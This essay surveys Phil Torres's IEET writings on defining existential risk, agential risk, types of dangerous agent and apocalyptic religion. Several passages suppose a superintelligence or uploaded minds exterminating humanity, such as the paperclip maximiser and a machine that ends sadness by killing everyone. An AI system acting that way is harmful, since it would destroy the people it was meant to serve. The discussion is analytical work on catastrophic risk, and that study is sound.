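# Phil Torres at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies: Existential Risk, Agential Risk and the Later Break with Longtermism

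## Torres at the IEET and the problem of defining existential risk

Émile P. Torres is a moral philosopher and intellectual historian who writes about human extinction and the ethics of new technologies. *Émile P. Torres*, a profile by the research institute Data & Society, where Torres is an affiliate, lists four books, the latest a history of the science and ethics of human extinction. Torres published the early work under the name Phil Torres, much of it between December 2014 and October 2016 through the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank with roots in transhumanism. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to move beyond present human limits and become "posthuman". In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Max More repeats a 1990 definition that describes transhumanists as wanting to speed up "the evolution of intelligent life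 beyond its currently human form".

In these years, Torres wrote about the risk that humanity will wipe itself out or permanently ruin its prospects. Torres argued that scholars of this risk had studied the technologies but neglected the people, groups and machines that might use them, a danger Torres named "agential risk". Before making that case at length, Torres wrote two essays in early 2015 about which disasters count as existential risks.

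### The institute and its journal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the bioethicist James J. Hughes founded the IEET as a nonprofit in 2004. It promoted the view, which it called technoprogressive, that technology, and human enhancement in particular, could make people in democratic societies freer and happier, given responsible public policy. "Affiliate scholar" was a loose title. When the IEET created it in 2010, the six charter members included a doctoral student, the head of a health-care consultancy and a privacy advocate. The institute said it wanted a closer relationship with scholars whose work it admired and wanted to promote. Regular contributors could also receive the title, and IEET's *B. J. Murphy* (2015) describes a technology writer who did. Torres had the title by June 2015, when Wikipedia's *Phil Torres (author)* (2015) mentioned it, and still had it in October 2016.

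According to the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Journal History*, Bostrom and David Pearce started the institute's peer-reviewed journal in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*, and the World Transhumanist Association published it until the IEET took over in November 2004. The contents list of the Journal of Evolution and Technology, as it was then called, includes Bostrom's paper "Existential Risks", which introduced the term in March 2002, before the IEET existed, and Torres's August 2016 paper on agential risk. Blackford (2014), in *Transhumanism and The Journal of Evolution and Technology*, wrote as its editor-in-chief that the journal would take work other journals might think too radical or speculative, including serious criticism of transhumanism.

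Torres's writings of the period, with the IEET's notices of them, run as follows:

- 4 December 2014: *When Mass Suicide Might be Morally Right*, on whether a utilitarian should let an artificial intelligence destroy humanity.
- 21 January 2015: *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*.
- 5 February 2015: *A New Typology of Risks*.
- 4 September 2015: an essay for the IEET on the "clash of eschatologies", eschatology being belief about the end of the world.
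- 30 October 2015: the founding of the X-Risks Institute, in IEET's *Phil Torres Establishes X-Risks Institute* (2015).
- 13 February 2016: the book *The End*, in IEET's *Phil Torres publishes book on Existential Risks* (2016).
- 26 February 2016: *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*.
- August 2016: the journal paper *Agential Risks*, which the IEET (2016) announced on the 21st.
- 11 October 2016: a podcast interview, in IEET's *Doomsday Dread* (2016).

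### The vocabulary

Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, defines an existential risk as any future event that would cause our extinction or permanently compromise our species' potential for advancement. Torres calls the first kind extinction risk and the second stagnation risk, in which humanity survives in a permanently and severely reduced state. Global catastrophic risk is broader and covers any possible worldwide disaster, whether or not humanity could recover from it.

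Most of the risks that worried researchers in this field come from dual-use technology, such as synthetic biology, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A more speculative source is superintelligence, a machine mind that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so such a mind would not necessarily be wise or kind. When announcing the X-Risks Institute, Torres explained that "intelligence" here means skill at finding means to an end, and that this skill does not determine the end.

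### Good extinction and bad extinction

Torres found two definitions of existential risk in use, both of which appear in Bostrom's 2002 paper. The more prominent one (here called the potential definition) is an outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom writes of risks to "humankind as a whole". Torres thought that most people in the field used the term this way, to mean the extinction of *Homo sapiens* (here called the species definition).

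The species definition has the advantage of objective criteria, while the potential definition depends on value judgements that Torres doubted facts could settle. If a volcanic winter lasting decades killed every human being but spared the chimpanzees, it would be unclear whether intelligent life had survived. Anyone who argued that a planet of chimpanzees falls far short of life's potential would have to explain what that potential was. For a transhumanist, it involves becoming posthuman and ever more productivity, information processing and growth. An anarcho-primitivist might think that humanity fulfils its potential by going back to hunting and gathering. Torres also objected to the word "permanently" because, read literally, the definition does not count a civilisation's collapse as an existential catastrophe if it recovers after a billion years in ruins.

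Torres's main argument, though, rests on two counterexamples, which they called "Gettier-like" after Edmund Gettier's cases of justified true beliefs that are not knowledge. The Problem of Good Extinction is a counterexample to the species definition. Over millions of years, natural selection turns humanity into a new species, *Gedanken experimentus*, wiser, fitter and more altruistic than any people so far. Its members can build technologies able to destroy the universe, but they know how to prevent anyone from using them that way. Under that definition, an existential catastrophe has occurred because *Homo sapiens* has gone extinct. Yet nothing bad has happened to anybody, and transhumanists hope for something like this outcome.

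"The Problem of Bad Extinction" uses a thought experiment to challenge the definition of existential risk in terms of potential. Engineers upload a human mind to a supercomputer, where it thinks orders of magnitude faster than a brain. It makes many copies of itself, which improve themselves until they are as far beyond us as we are beyond guinea pigs. The original mind belonged to a religious extremist, and under the orthogonality thesis the copies can remain extremists however intelligent they become. They exterminate humanity, then settle the cosmos and live happily, with unprecedented economic growth. Earth-originating intelligent life survives, and its potential is intact by a transhumanist measure, so the definition does not count the extermination of humanity as an existential catastrophe.

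Good Extinction seems decisive, because anyone who equates existential catastrophe with the end of a biological species has to call a happy outcome a disaster. Bad Extinction works only if one accepts growth and expansion as the measure of potential, as Torres conceded in a footnote. Bostrom later wrote of potential for "desirable" development in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), and a defender of Bostrom can deny that a galaxy of triumphant fanatics is desirable. But if the fanatics' lives are as good as described, the verdict is less obviously wrong on an impartial view, and Torres had argued seven weeks earlier that a utilitarian might have to accept something similar.

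Torres proposed to fix both faults by specifying whose destruction counts. On this definition, an existential risk is a catastrophe that is global, transgenerational and terminal for "either our current population or any future population that we care about". A footnote adds populations we would care about if we knew of them. The arrival of *Gedanken experimentus* is not a catastrophe, because we would be glad to become that species, but the arrival of the uploads is, because they wipe out the current population. Torres offered the definition as perhaps a small step in the right direction.

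### Splitting scope into space and time

Torres had a separate complaint about the grid on which Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković placed existential risks in their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The grid is based on the usual analysis of a risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences. Bostrom divided the consequences into scope, or how many people the event affects, and intensity, or how badly it affects them. The vertical axis shows scope as personal, local, global or transgenerational, and the horizontal axis shows intensity as imperceptible, endurable or terminal. Existential risks are in the top right corner, where scope is transgenerational and intensity is terminal.

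"Personal", "local" and "global" describe extent in space, while "transgenerational" describes extent in time but is ranked above "global" as if it were the next size up. Torres pointed out that this leaves no category for a survivable germline mutation, a heritable change that starts in one person and passes to all their descendants. Ageing is also hard to classify, because it kills everyone on Earth but does not end the human lineage. It appears with a question mark in Bostrom and Ćirković's own grid.

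Torres divided scope into how many people an event affects at a given moment and how many it affects over a period of time. Torres also restored the dictionary meaning of "terminal", which Bostrom had used for both death and any permanent and drastic loss in quality of life, so that some "terminal" disasters had survivors. Torres dropped "imperceptible" because an imperceptible harm is just a very mild endurable one. This scheme classifies some of the examples from the two essays as follows.

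| Event | Spatial scope | Temporal scope | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivable skin cancer | Personal | Generational | Endurable |
| Survivable germline mutation | Personal | Transgenerational | Endurable |
| Superstorm Sandy, 2012 | Local | Generational | Endurable |
| Ageing | Global | Generational | Terminal |
| Permanent, oppressive world dictatorship | Global | Transgenerational | Endurable |
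| Total human extinction | Global | Transgenerational | Terminal |

This is a real improvement. Ageing and extinction now differ only in their temporal scope, which is the right difference, because ageing kills every member of the population but only extinction ends the population itself. The scheme also has problems. It makes every event of global scope a global catastrophic risk, including ageing, which stretches the term well beyond disasters. A footnote defines "transgenerational" as something like "permanent" or "irreversible", so the civilisation that recovers after a billion years is as hard to classify as before. Counting the people whom extinction affects across time also means counting people who will now never exist. Bostrom's earlier definition did the same by covering all generations that "could come to exist", but moral philosophers dispute whether a person who is never born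 can suffer a loss.

Torres criticised the grid but kept most of what Bostrom had meant by it. Torres withdrew an earlier suggestion to reserve "existential risk" for total extinction. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued that the death of everyone is far worse than the death of 99 per cent, because only the former rules out any later civilisation. Torres replied that a permanent world dictatorship could rule out lives worth living just as effectively, and that nobody can learn from either disaster and do better next time. The definition therefore still includes the worst survivable cases as well as extinction. However, the new typology cannot separate those cases from milder ones, because a mild permanent loss and a terrible one are both global, transgenerational and endurable. Telling them apart still requires Bostrom's qualifier "drastically".

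### Who "we" are

Torres, posting on a discussion forum as philosophytorres, summed up the objection to Bostrom's definition by calling its account of whom an existential risk affects "too promiscuous". The reference to populations "we care about" narrows the account by leaving the decision to "us", but Torres did not say who "we" are. An anarcho-primitivist and a transhumanist care about different futures, so if *Gedanken experimentus* were part machine, one might mourn its destruction and the other might not. Torres had criticized the word "potential" because no facts could settle what it means, and the same is true of "care".

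A worse difficulty, which looks like Bad Extinction again, is that Torres's definition can exclude the extinction of humanity. Our descendants in ten thousand years might be human beings with customs so cruel that nobody alive now would care about them, even knowing all about them. If a plague then killed them all, the definition would not count this as an existential catastrophe, because they would be neither our current population nor a future population we care about.

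In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves also rejects the species definition, partly for the reason behind Good Extinction, that evolution into a distinct species would not in itself be cause for concern. Greaves adds an objection that Torres missed. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only when the universe can no longer support life, so only premature extinction can be the catastrophe. A better extinction-based definition would therefore refer to the premature end of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. Greaves finds even this too narrow, as Torres did in the February essay, because it omits permanent dictatorship and permanent collapse.

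On "potential" Greaves is more exact than either Bostrom or Torres. Suppose it means the value of the best future still possible. Then a dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of overthrow has destroyed no potential, since the best future remains possible. Suppose it means how well things would go if humanity chose the best course open to it. That assumes away the dictatorship, which is terrible because humanity will not be choosing well. What remains is expected value, the average of how good the possible futures would be, weighted by their probabilities. Leaving aside a condition that the loss be permanent, an event C is an existential catastrophe on Greaves's preferred account if

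E[V] − E_C[V] > α (E[V] − E_X[V])

Here E[V] is the expected value of the future as things stand, E_C[V] is its expected value if C happens, and E_X[V] is its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The fraction α is large; Greaves mentions 90 per cent and 50 per cent as reasonable choices. Suppose the future is worth 100, extinction 0, and life under the dictatorship also 0. With a 1 per cent chance of escape back to 100, the takeover leaves an expected value of 1, a loss of 99, so it counts. Torres's scheme handles this case badly, because its survivable catastrophes are ones from which recovery is "by definition impossible".

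In "supposing C happens", Greaves asks what C would bring about rather than what C would be evidence for. For example, if a population learns years after a takeover that its dictatorship was unbreakable all along, the discovery is dreadful news, but the catastrophe was the takeover.

This account classifies Good Extinction as Torres wanted, but probably classifies Bad Extinction the opposite way. Greaves reads "humanity" as short for Earth-originating intelligent sentient life, and holds that its replacement by another kind of being need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the newcomers have the intelligence and sentience that make humans matter. Happy fanatics in large enough numbers would meet this standard. The disagreement is therefore about partiality. Torres wanted the uploads' victory to count as a disaster for us "however superior their moral status", and a definition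 that refers to what we care about is one way to ensure that. An impartial definition cannot do so, but Greaves would not see that as a defect.

Greaves thinks that disagreement about values does not defeat either approach. People with different values can share a descriptive definition and dispute how bad the events are, or share an evaluative one and dispute which events it covers, and neither arrangement is clearly better. This is a fair defence of Torres against the charge of mere vagueness, but it is less help when a small group of researchers chooses the values for everyone. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the dominant approach defines existential risk by the loss of very large amounts of value, and that it does so on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions, values most people do not share. (Longtermists make the far future a key moral priority.)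 Torres wrote the "we" of January 2015 from within the field's first wave, but later came to a similar view of the field's origins. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, trace that wave to an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian outlook.

By December 2016 Torres had dropped the phrase. The definition Torres gave in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that month applies both halves of Bostrom's definition to "our species" and, read strictly, brings back the problem of Good Extinction. This doesn't matter for most of the dangers Torres went on to discuss, since a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that kills everyone is an existential catastrophe under any of these definitions. The choice of definition does matter for a superintelligence, which could replace humanity as well as destroy it.

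## Agential risk: who would destroy the world?

Torres gave their fullest answer in an August 2016 paper for the IEET's journal, written to found a subfield called "agential riskology". Torres complained that when researchers on existential risk mentioned agents at all, they usually stopped at a word such as "psychopath" or "terrorist". In a notice, the IEET compared this to studying a gun pointed at your head while ignoring whoever is holding it.

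### Agents and tools

Torres defines an agent as anything that can choose its own actions, whatever it is made of, and a tool as any technology that could serve an agent's purposes. A technology has only "risk potential" until an agent uses it. Torres calls the combination an agent-tool coupling and holds that a catastrophe requires both parts. An engineered pandemic, for example, requires someone to engineer it. This claim applies to one of the three families into which Torres sorts existential risks by cause, the misuse of dual-use technology. Asteroids and supervolcanoes need no agent, and Torres treats climate change and the loss of species as accidental by-products of industrial civilisation.

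Even within that family, the rule was never strict. Torres's short essay of February 2016, which first proposed the subfield, allowed for "one or two exceptions". By 2017 Torres was writing that the coupling is necessary "under normal circumstances", a phrase from Torres's textbook that Umbrello (2018) quotes in a review titled *Phil Torres's Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*. This weaker claim is enough for the argument, which only requires that agents usually matter.

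To show that agents matter, Torres imagines two worlds. World X has many technologies that could wipe out its inhabitants, a compassionate species that almost never turns to violence. World Y has only one such technology, but its species is warlike. Y is more likely to destroy itself, even though X has more dangerous technologies. In a version for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that December, Torres gave nearly everyone in the peaceful world access to the weapons, and only a quarter of people in the violent world access to its single weapon. The example shows that a count of weapons can mislead. It cannot show how much agents matter on Earth, where people are neither as peaceful as those in X nor as violent as those in Y. It also sets aside accidents, which Torres suggested were the most likely way for X to end.

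### The doomsday button

Torres thinks surprisingly few kinds of agent would deliberately press a button that destroyed the world, even if everyone on Earth could reach one. Someone who wanted extinction would have to be both suicidal, placing no value on their own survival, and omnicidal, wanting everyone else dead. That rules out most states and political terrorists. North Korea and al-Qaeda want to change humanity rather than destroy it, and a kamikaze pilot dies so that a group may live. Someone who wanted to cause stagnation would not have to meet either condition, because they could try to cripple civilisation permanently while hoping to survive and without meaning to kill anybody.

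The two conditions for extinction are too strong. A man who killed everyone else but wanted to live on alone would still end the species when he died a few decades later. One of Torres's own examples, a button that sterilises everybody, would cause extinction without killing anyone. A superintelligence could also exterminate humanity and survive.

The February essay had a better criterion. Torres wrote that most dangerous agents care about "post-conflict group preservation", meaning that they want the people or movement they are fighting for to survive the violence. This explains the cases of North Korea and the kamikaze pilot without reference to how anyone feels about their own death. It is not a complete safeguard, because the group can be very small, and a plan to spare only a few people could cause extinction through a single miscalculation. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential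 Terrorism*, describe a radical environmental group called RISE that wanted to exterminate everyone except a few enlightened revolutionaries, who would then repopulate the world.

### Five types of agent

The first of the five types in the August paper is superintelligence, which researchers had usually classed as a technological risk. Torres accepts that a narrow AI system is a tool, but a system with human-level intelligence makes its own decisions in pursuit of its own goals, so it counts as an agent under the definition. The February essay added that it would not have to be conscious. It would not have to hate anyone either. A machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible might take human bodies for their atoms, and a machine told to end human sadness might do so by killing everyone. A superintelligence could also think a million times faster than a brain, getting through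 a year of thinking every 31 seconds. It would still need tools, but it could seize existing ones or invent its own.

Torres is right to call such a machine an agent, since the questions to ask about it concern its goals. But the threshold is odd, because Torres defines agency as the capacity to choose actions and then grants it to machines only once they reach a certain level of intelligence. A system might choose its own steps towards a goal long before it could match a person at everything. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, instead describes a wide spectrum between humans and AIs as sources of risk, along which AI systems work at different levels of autonomy.

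Idiosyncratic actors, the second type, have private grievances. Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold killed thirteen people at Columbine High School in 1999 and would have killed many more had their bombs worked. Torres asks what would have happened if they had hated everyone, not just their schoolmates. Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder in a long zoning dispute, armoured a bulldozer in 2004 and demolished buildings in his town for more than two hours before shooting himself. He killed no one else. Torres takes Columbine as a model for extinction and Heemeyer's attack as a model for the destruction of civilisation, and thinks this type may have the most potential members.

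Torres describes how an ecoterrorist might justify exterminating humanity. If cockroaches had halved the world's wild vertebrates in forty years, people would exterminate them, and a radical could apply the same logic to humans. Torres stresses that most environmental movements are peaceful. The exceptions include James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building in 2010 and wanted people to stop having children, and Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who wanted to bring down technological society but not to kill off humanity.

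Religious terrorists are the fourth type, and the apocalyptic ones worry Torres most. Some groups, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, have looked forward to a world-destroying war, and others, such as Heaven's Gate, have killed themselves. But Torres concedes that no notable group has combined suicide with omnicide, so by Torres's own criteria no religious terrorists have yet sought extinction. As possible causes of stagnation, Torres adds al-Qaeda, which seeks worldwide Islamic law, and American "dominionists", who want a state based on the Bible. Achieving either aim would be disastrous for a secular society, but the result would not obviously be irreversible, which Torres's definition of stagnation requires.

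Rogue states come last and threaten only stagnation. North Korea might grow into a permanent world dictatorship, or a demagogue might capture a world government that was benign at first. The February essay had left states off the list. In that essay, Torres put North Korea among the agents that care about their own group's survival, and said only that its conquest of the world might be a catastrophe of "near-existential proportions".

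Heemeyer's role also changed between the two versions. In February he represented the person with a death wish who wants to take everyone along, but by August he was the man who destroys property and spares lives. The facts of his case had not changed, so the switch shows how much the button test depends on who interprets the motive. Torres says that Harris and Klebold "would have pushed it" and that Lee "probably" would have. All three were dead, and the evidence is thin. Lee, for example, was demanding better television programmes, which suggests that he still hoped to persuade an audience.

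Torres responds in a footnote to the objection that the evidence is anecdotal, arguing that when one person may be able to destroy the world, the statistical anomalies are the people to study. This is a good reason to study them, but it doesn't show how many there are. Better evidence would come from people who had themselves considered pressing a button that would destroy the world. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote the Finnish activist Pentti Linkola, who said that he would press a button and sacrifice himself if "millions of people would die", though even he did not speak of killing everyone.

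### Catastrophe by mistake

Torres borrows the astronomer Martin Rees's distinction between error and terror, meaning catastrophes that agents cause by accident and those they cause on purpose. Far more agents could cause a catastrophe by accident than would want to cause one. Torres points to mistakes in well-regulated government laboratories and asks what to expect from hobbyists working with almost no oversight. Agents who intend harm can also cause a catastrophe by accident. A doomsday cult might have an accident while preparing for its chosen day, or a state might start a limited war and misjudge how far it will escalate.

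Torres put numbers to this in December 2016. Suppose that 500 people in a world of 10 billion have access to a doomsday button, and that each has a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by accident. If n people act independently and each has a probability p of causing the catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With n = 500 and p = 1 per cent, the chance of catastrophe within the decade is about 99 per cent. With the same 500 people, it falls to 39 per cent if p is 0.1 per cent, and to 5 per cent if p is 0.01 per cent. Nobody knows which value of p is closest to the truth, because nobody has observed people with doomsday buttons, and nobody knows n either. The calculation also assumes that each person's chance of causing a catastrophe is independent of everyone else's. If all 500 relied on the same safety system, which either held for everyone or failed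 for everyone, a 1 per cent failure rate would mean a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe.

The formula shows how small risks add up when many people have access or the period is long. The 5 per cent risk per decade becomes 39 per cent over a century. The formula also contradicts the verdict on world X. Ten billion gentle people, each with a one-in-a-billion chance per decade of accidentally destroying the world, would almost certainly destroy it within ten years.

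Torres thought that a superintelligence could err too. In December 2014 Torres called this the "clumsy fingers problem", meaning that a machine that sincerely meant humanity well might still destroy it by accident, since "a genius might also be a goofball". In the 2016 paper Torres called the same idea the "orthogonality thesis of fallibility", which holds that higher intelligence has no strong connection with the capacity to avoid errors. As evidence Torres cited humanity, the most intelligent animal and the only one to have caused a climate crisis and invented new ways to go extinct.

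This evidence does not support the thesis. Humans do more damage than chimpanzees because they have more power, but they may still make fewer mistakes per decision. Much of the damage is not a mistake in the relevant sense, since people burn coal knowing roughly what it does. Torres contradicted the thesis four months later, writing that studies link general intelligence to fewer accidents and suggesting cognitive enhancement as a protection against error. A narrower claim is still possible, since intelligence may make each error less likely but the worst error much larger. A superintelligence that rarely made mistakes could then be more dangerous than one that made them often.

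### Whether Torres was first

Torres presented the typology as a task "that no one has yet attempted", although others had already examined one agent, superintelligence. Scholars of terrorism had also done some similar work. Moore's *Nuclear Terrorism* reviews a 2005 book by Charles Ferguson, William Potter and colleagues that sorts terrorist groups into four kinds by motive: apocalyptic, politico-religious, nationalist or separatist, and single-issue. The book weighs each kind's reasons for and against using a nuclear device and concludes that few groups have the motivation or the capability. Its apocalyptic category, which includes Aum Shinrikyo, is nearly the same as Torres's.

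This work was also available to existential risk researchers. *Catastrophic nuclear terrorism* (Ackerman and Potter, 2008) examined terrorists' motives and capabilities in a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume from which Torres cites other chapters. The button had a precedent too. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote a 2003 passage in which Rees describes millions of fingers on "the button of a Doomsday machine", where one person's irrationality or error could kill everyone. Torres could still fairly claim to have offered a typology that covered all the technologies and included machines alongside human beings, and to have asked whether each type would want extinction or only collapse.

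### How the list changed

Torres kept revising the types. The table compares the 2016 lists with the list from two 2018 papers, as summarised in *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026).

| Type of agent | February 2016 | August 2016 | December 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Idiosyncratic actors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ecoterrorists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
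| Religious or apocalyptic terrorists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rogue states | No | Yes | No | No |
| Negative utilitarians | No | No | Yes | Yes, as "misguided moral actors" |
| Hostile extraterrestrials | No | No | No | Yes |

Negative utilitarians hold that morality's ultimate aim is to minimise suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that this seems to recommend painlessly killing everyone, and Torres inferred that believers might become dangerous once they had the means. That inference is hasty. Kallenborn and Ackerman, who credit Torres with drawing their attention to the idea, had seen no violent group explicitly adopt it by 2023. Knutsson (2017) notes that critics who press Smart's objection usually hold some other consequentialist view, most often traditional utilitarianism. That view faces a similar objection, since Torres argued in 2014 that a utilitarian might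 have to let a happier machine kill everybody.

One of the 2018 papers surveyed people who had wished for the end of humanity or of civilisation. This gave the button test better evidence. According to FJehn, Harris had written in his diaries of wanting to kill mankind, so Torres no longer had to infer a wish to kill everyone from an attack on a school. The other paper discussed information hazards, which Bostrom (2011) defines as risks from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. Agential riskology could itself create such risks. Torres had suggested in 2016 that governments work out which agents would favour which technologies, and that analysis could help the agents as much as the police.

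Torres made the largest change in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023), which sorts agents by their goals. These may be the death of a large part of humanity, the destruction of civilisation, worldwide violence or an apocalyptic war, or human extinction. Torres treats them as largely independent of motive. This fixes a fault in the 2016 typology, which grouped Lee with Kaczynski because both cared about nature, although Lee wanted people to stop having children and Kaczynski wanted to end industry. The paper's abstract defines agential risk by agents "willing to destroy the world", which excludes people who might destroy it by mistake. According to the abstract, Torres first proposed the approach in 2018, two years after the paper that announced the subfield.

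### Wider access and the wish to use it

For terror, the p in the formula combines the chance that a person with access wants a catastrophe with the chance that they succeed if they try. AI can raise the chance of success, and it can raise n by giving more people access to dangerous knowledge, but it does not follow that more people will want everyone dead. Chin separates intent from ability when classifying attacks with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In these attacks, the intent is human, and the AI model helps a malicious person act more efficiently.

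Evidence about access to biological weapons is changing quickly. In September 2025 Chin reported that there were no credible claims of AI models suggesting previously unknown routes to these weapons. This does not show how much models help people follow known routes, and models have become much more capable since then. Kallenborn and Ackerman had already described a steady fall in the education and skill that biotechnology requires, but noted that experts disagree about how much this helps terrorists.

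On intent, FJehn mentions the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, which they attribute to efilism, an anti-natalist ideology. The attack shows that hostility to new life can lead to violence, but it is much weaker evidence of a wish to kill everyone. The bomber also used conventional means.

Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that, among eight billion people, at least a handful would choose human extinction. They take comfort from how difficult it would be to bring about, especially for someone acting alone. A group would need a shared motive, which few ideologies could supply. They judge terrorism extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term, but they add a route that Torres had missed. A group with modest means could sabotage a defence against another catastrophe, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid, even if it did not want the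 catastrophe to happen.

All this counts against a prediction Torres made in 2014. Torres expected lone wolves to become the growing danger because deranged individuals outnumber malevolent groups, which in turn outnumber evil empires. But the risk also depends on how likely each kind of actor is to succeed. In a 2020 model of biological risk by Sandberg and Nelson, as FJehn describes it, an attacker must have the idea, make it work, avoid capture and operate on a global scale, and each step takes resources. The few powerful actors are therefore more likely to complete every step than the many weak ones, unless technology makes the steps considerably easier.

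### The people who build the button

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, focuses on powerful actors. His 2021 article "Agents of Doom" traces nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to a single source, "secretive, unchecked, power", as quoted in a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). In the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he blames the military-industrial complex, big tech and the fossil fuel industry rather than human nature.

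FJehn adds that the sources are concentrated, with the United States and Russia holding almost 90 per cent of all nuclear weapons and around 100 producers accounting for the great bulk of carbon emissions. On this view, Torres was wrong in 2016 to describe climate change as a by-product of civilisation with no particular agent behind it.

Torres asked who would want a catastrophe, while Kemp asks who would be responsible for one. The institutions Kemp names mostly want profit or an advantage over rivals. In 2023 Torres proposed integrating the two approaches, arguing that humanity has to deal with both dangers this century. The proposal makes sense, because a person who wants to cause a catastrophe depends on someone else having built the means to do it.

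Adding institutions to the list would still not be enough to join them. A company that knowingly risks other people's lives has not made a mistake, but it does not intend a disaster either, so it fits neither error nor terror. Torres had noted this gap in 2014, writing that the indifference of a machine that takes people apart to make paperclips was "neither error nor terror". A firm that discounts the deaths it may cause is indifferent in much the same way.

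One person can also be both kinds of agent. FJehn cites a 2020 report by Althaus and Baumann on malevolent people in positions of power, such as Hitler and Stalin. Torres's demagogue who captures a world government fits the same description. FJehn suggests scrutinizing people who already work inside powerful institutions the way high-security laboratories scrutinize their staff.

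## Religion, apocalypse and The End

Torres came to study dangerous agents through religion. Pitchstone, an atheist press, published *The End: What Science and Religion Tell Us About the Apocalypse* in February 2016, with a foreword by the IEET's Russell Blackford. The book's thesis, according to the IEET's notice, is that much of humanity already believes in an apocalypse but worries about the wrong one, which makes a real catastrophe more likely. Many believers might ignore the threats scientists describe, and a few might use new technology to act out a prophecy.

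Only two of the fourteen chapters that Goodreads lists for *The End*, the twelfth and thirteenth, are mainly about religion. Most of the others cover secular dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics, superintelligence, climate change and supervolcanoes. One considers whether we live in a computer simulation, and the last proposes strategies for survival.

In *The End, by Phil Torres*, a favourable review in Mountain Beltway, a geology teacher found the accounts of scripture the least engaging part of the book. The reviewer thought they proved worthwhile once Torres turned to how prophecy might guide people with access to dual-use technology. Torres also offered this as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have found no sign of other civilisations. Perhaps they all acquired powerful technology while still holding ancient beliefs, and destroyed themselves. We can't test this idea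 because we have no other civilisation to examine.

### Worrying about the wrong apocalypse

In the IEET essay of September 2015, Torres had already accused believers of neglecting real dangers. Christianity and Islam teach that some people will survive the end and live on in a remade world. For anyone who believes this literally, human extinction is impossible and existential risk studies has no subject matter. Such believers may even welcome droughts and epidemics as signs that the end is near. Torres's example was John Shimkus, a Republican congressman who dismissed fears about global warming at a 2009 hearing because God had promised Noah never to flood the earth again.

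The argument holds for extinction but for little else. A believer who trusts a promise that somebody will survive still has ordinary reasons to prevent a nuclear war, since it could kill their own family. Shimkus is also only one politician. Torres added in an interview with Gilliland and Ivanova in *Existential Risks to Humanity* that denial of climate change is most common among Christians in the United States. However, party loyalty could explain much of that.

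The September essay also described a "clash of eschatologies", in which rival groups each believe they have a part in the last days. In Iraq and Syria, the Islamic State was fighting Shia militias such as the Mahdi Army, named after the messianic figure whom many Muslims expect before the Day of Judgement. In the United States, John Hagee led the lobby group Christians United for Israel and believed a nuclear showdown with Iran was inevitable. Hagee is a dispensationalist, one of a group of Christians who expect Jesus to take believers to heaven in the Rapture, before seven years of tribulation and the battle of Armageddon. They believe none of this can happen without a Jewish state in Palestine.

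In October 2015 Torres founded the X-Risks Institute to study religion and advanced technology together. Torres wrote in the announcement, published by the IEET, that the two were "on a collision course" because faith was growing worldwide while biotechnology and nanotechnology were making destructive power available to ever smaller groups. The institute also planned to study other questions, including what would become of religion if people lived for centuries and whether a superintelligence might come to believe in God.

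### Spectators and participants

Most people who expect the end of the world wait for it, a kind of belief Torres called a spectator sport. Commenting on one poll, the Catholic columnist Diogenes (2010) wrote in *the Apocalypse, by popular demand* that public opinion can move an economy or an election but "won't affect the timing of the Second Coming". The historian Richard Landes uses the term "active cataclysmic" for the dangerous kind of belief, whose holders think they have a duty to bring about the end through violence.

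Torres's clearest case is Aum Shinrikyo. The Japanese cult expected a third world war that only people with great karma, or with the cult's protection, would survive. In 1995 its members tried to trigger these events by releasing the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, which killed 12 people and sickened up to 5,000. According to Torres, the Islamic State regarded its leader as the eighth of twelve caliphs before the apocalypse. It expected to defeat "Roman" (Western) forces at the Syrian town of Dabiq. Part of its army would then take Constantinople, the Antichrist would appear and Jesus would descend in Damascus.

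Both groups expected to have survivors, so the more likely danger from such a group is a war or plague that goes further than it intended. Torres accused one set of believers of blindness and another of violence, but the two are more worrying in the same person. Someone who believes God has guaranteed the survival of the faithful has less reason than a secular terrorist to fear that an engineered disease might kill everybody.

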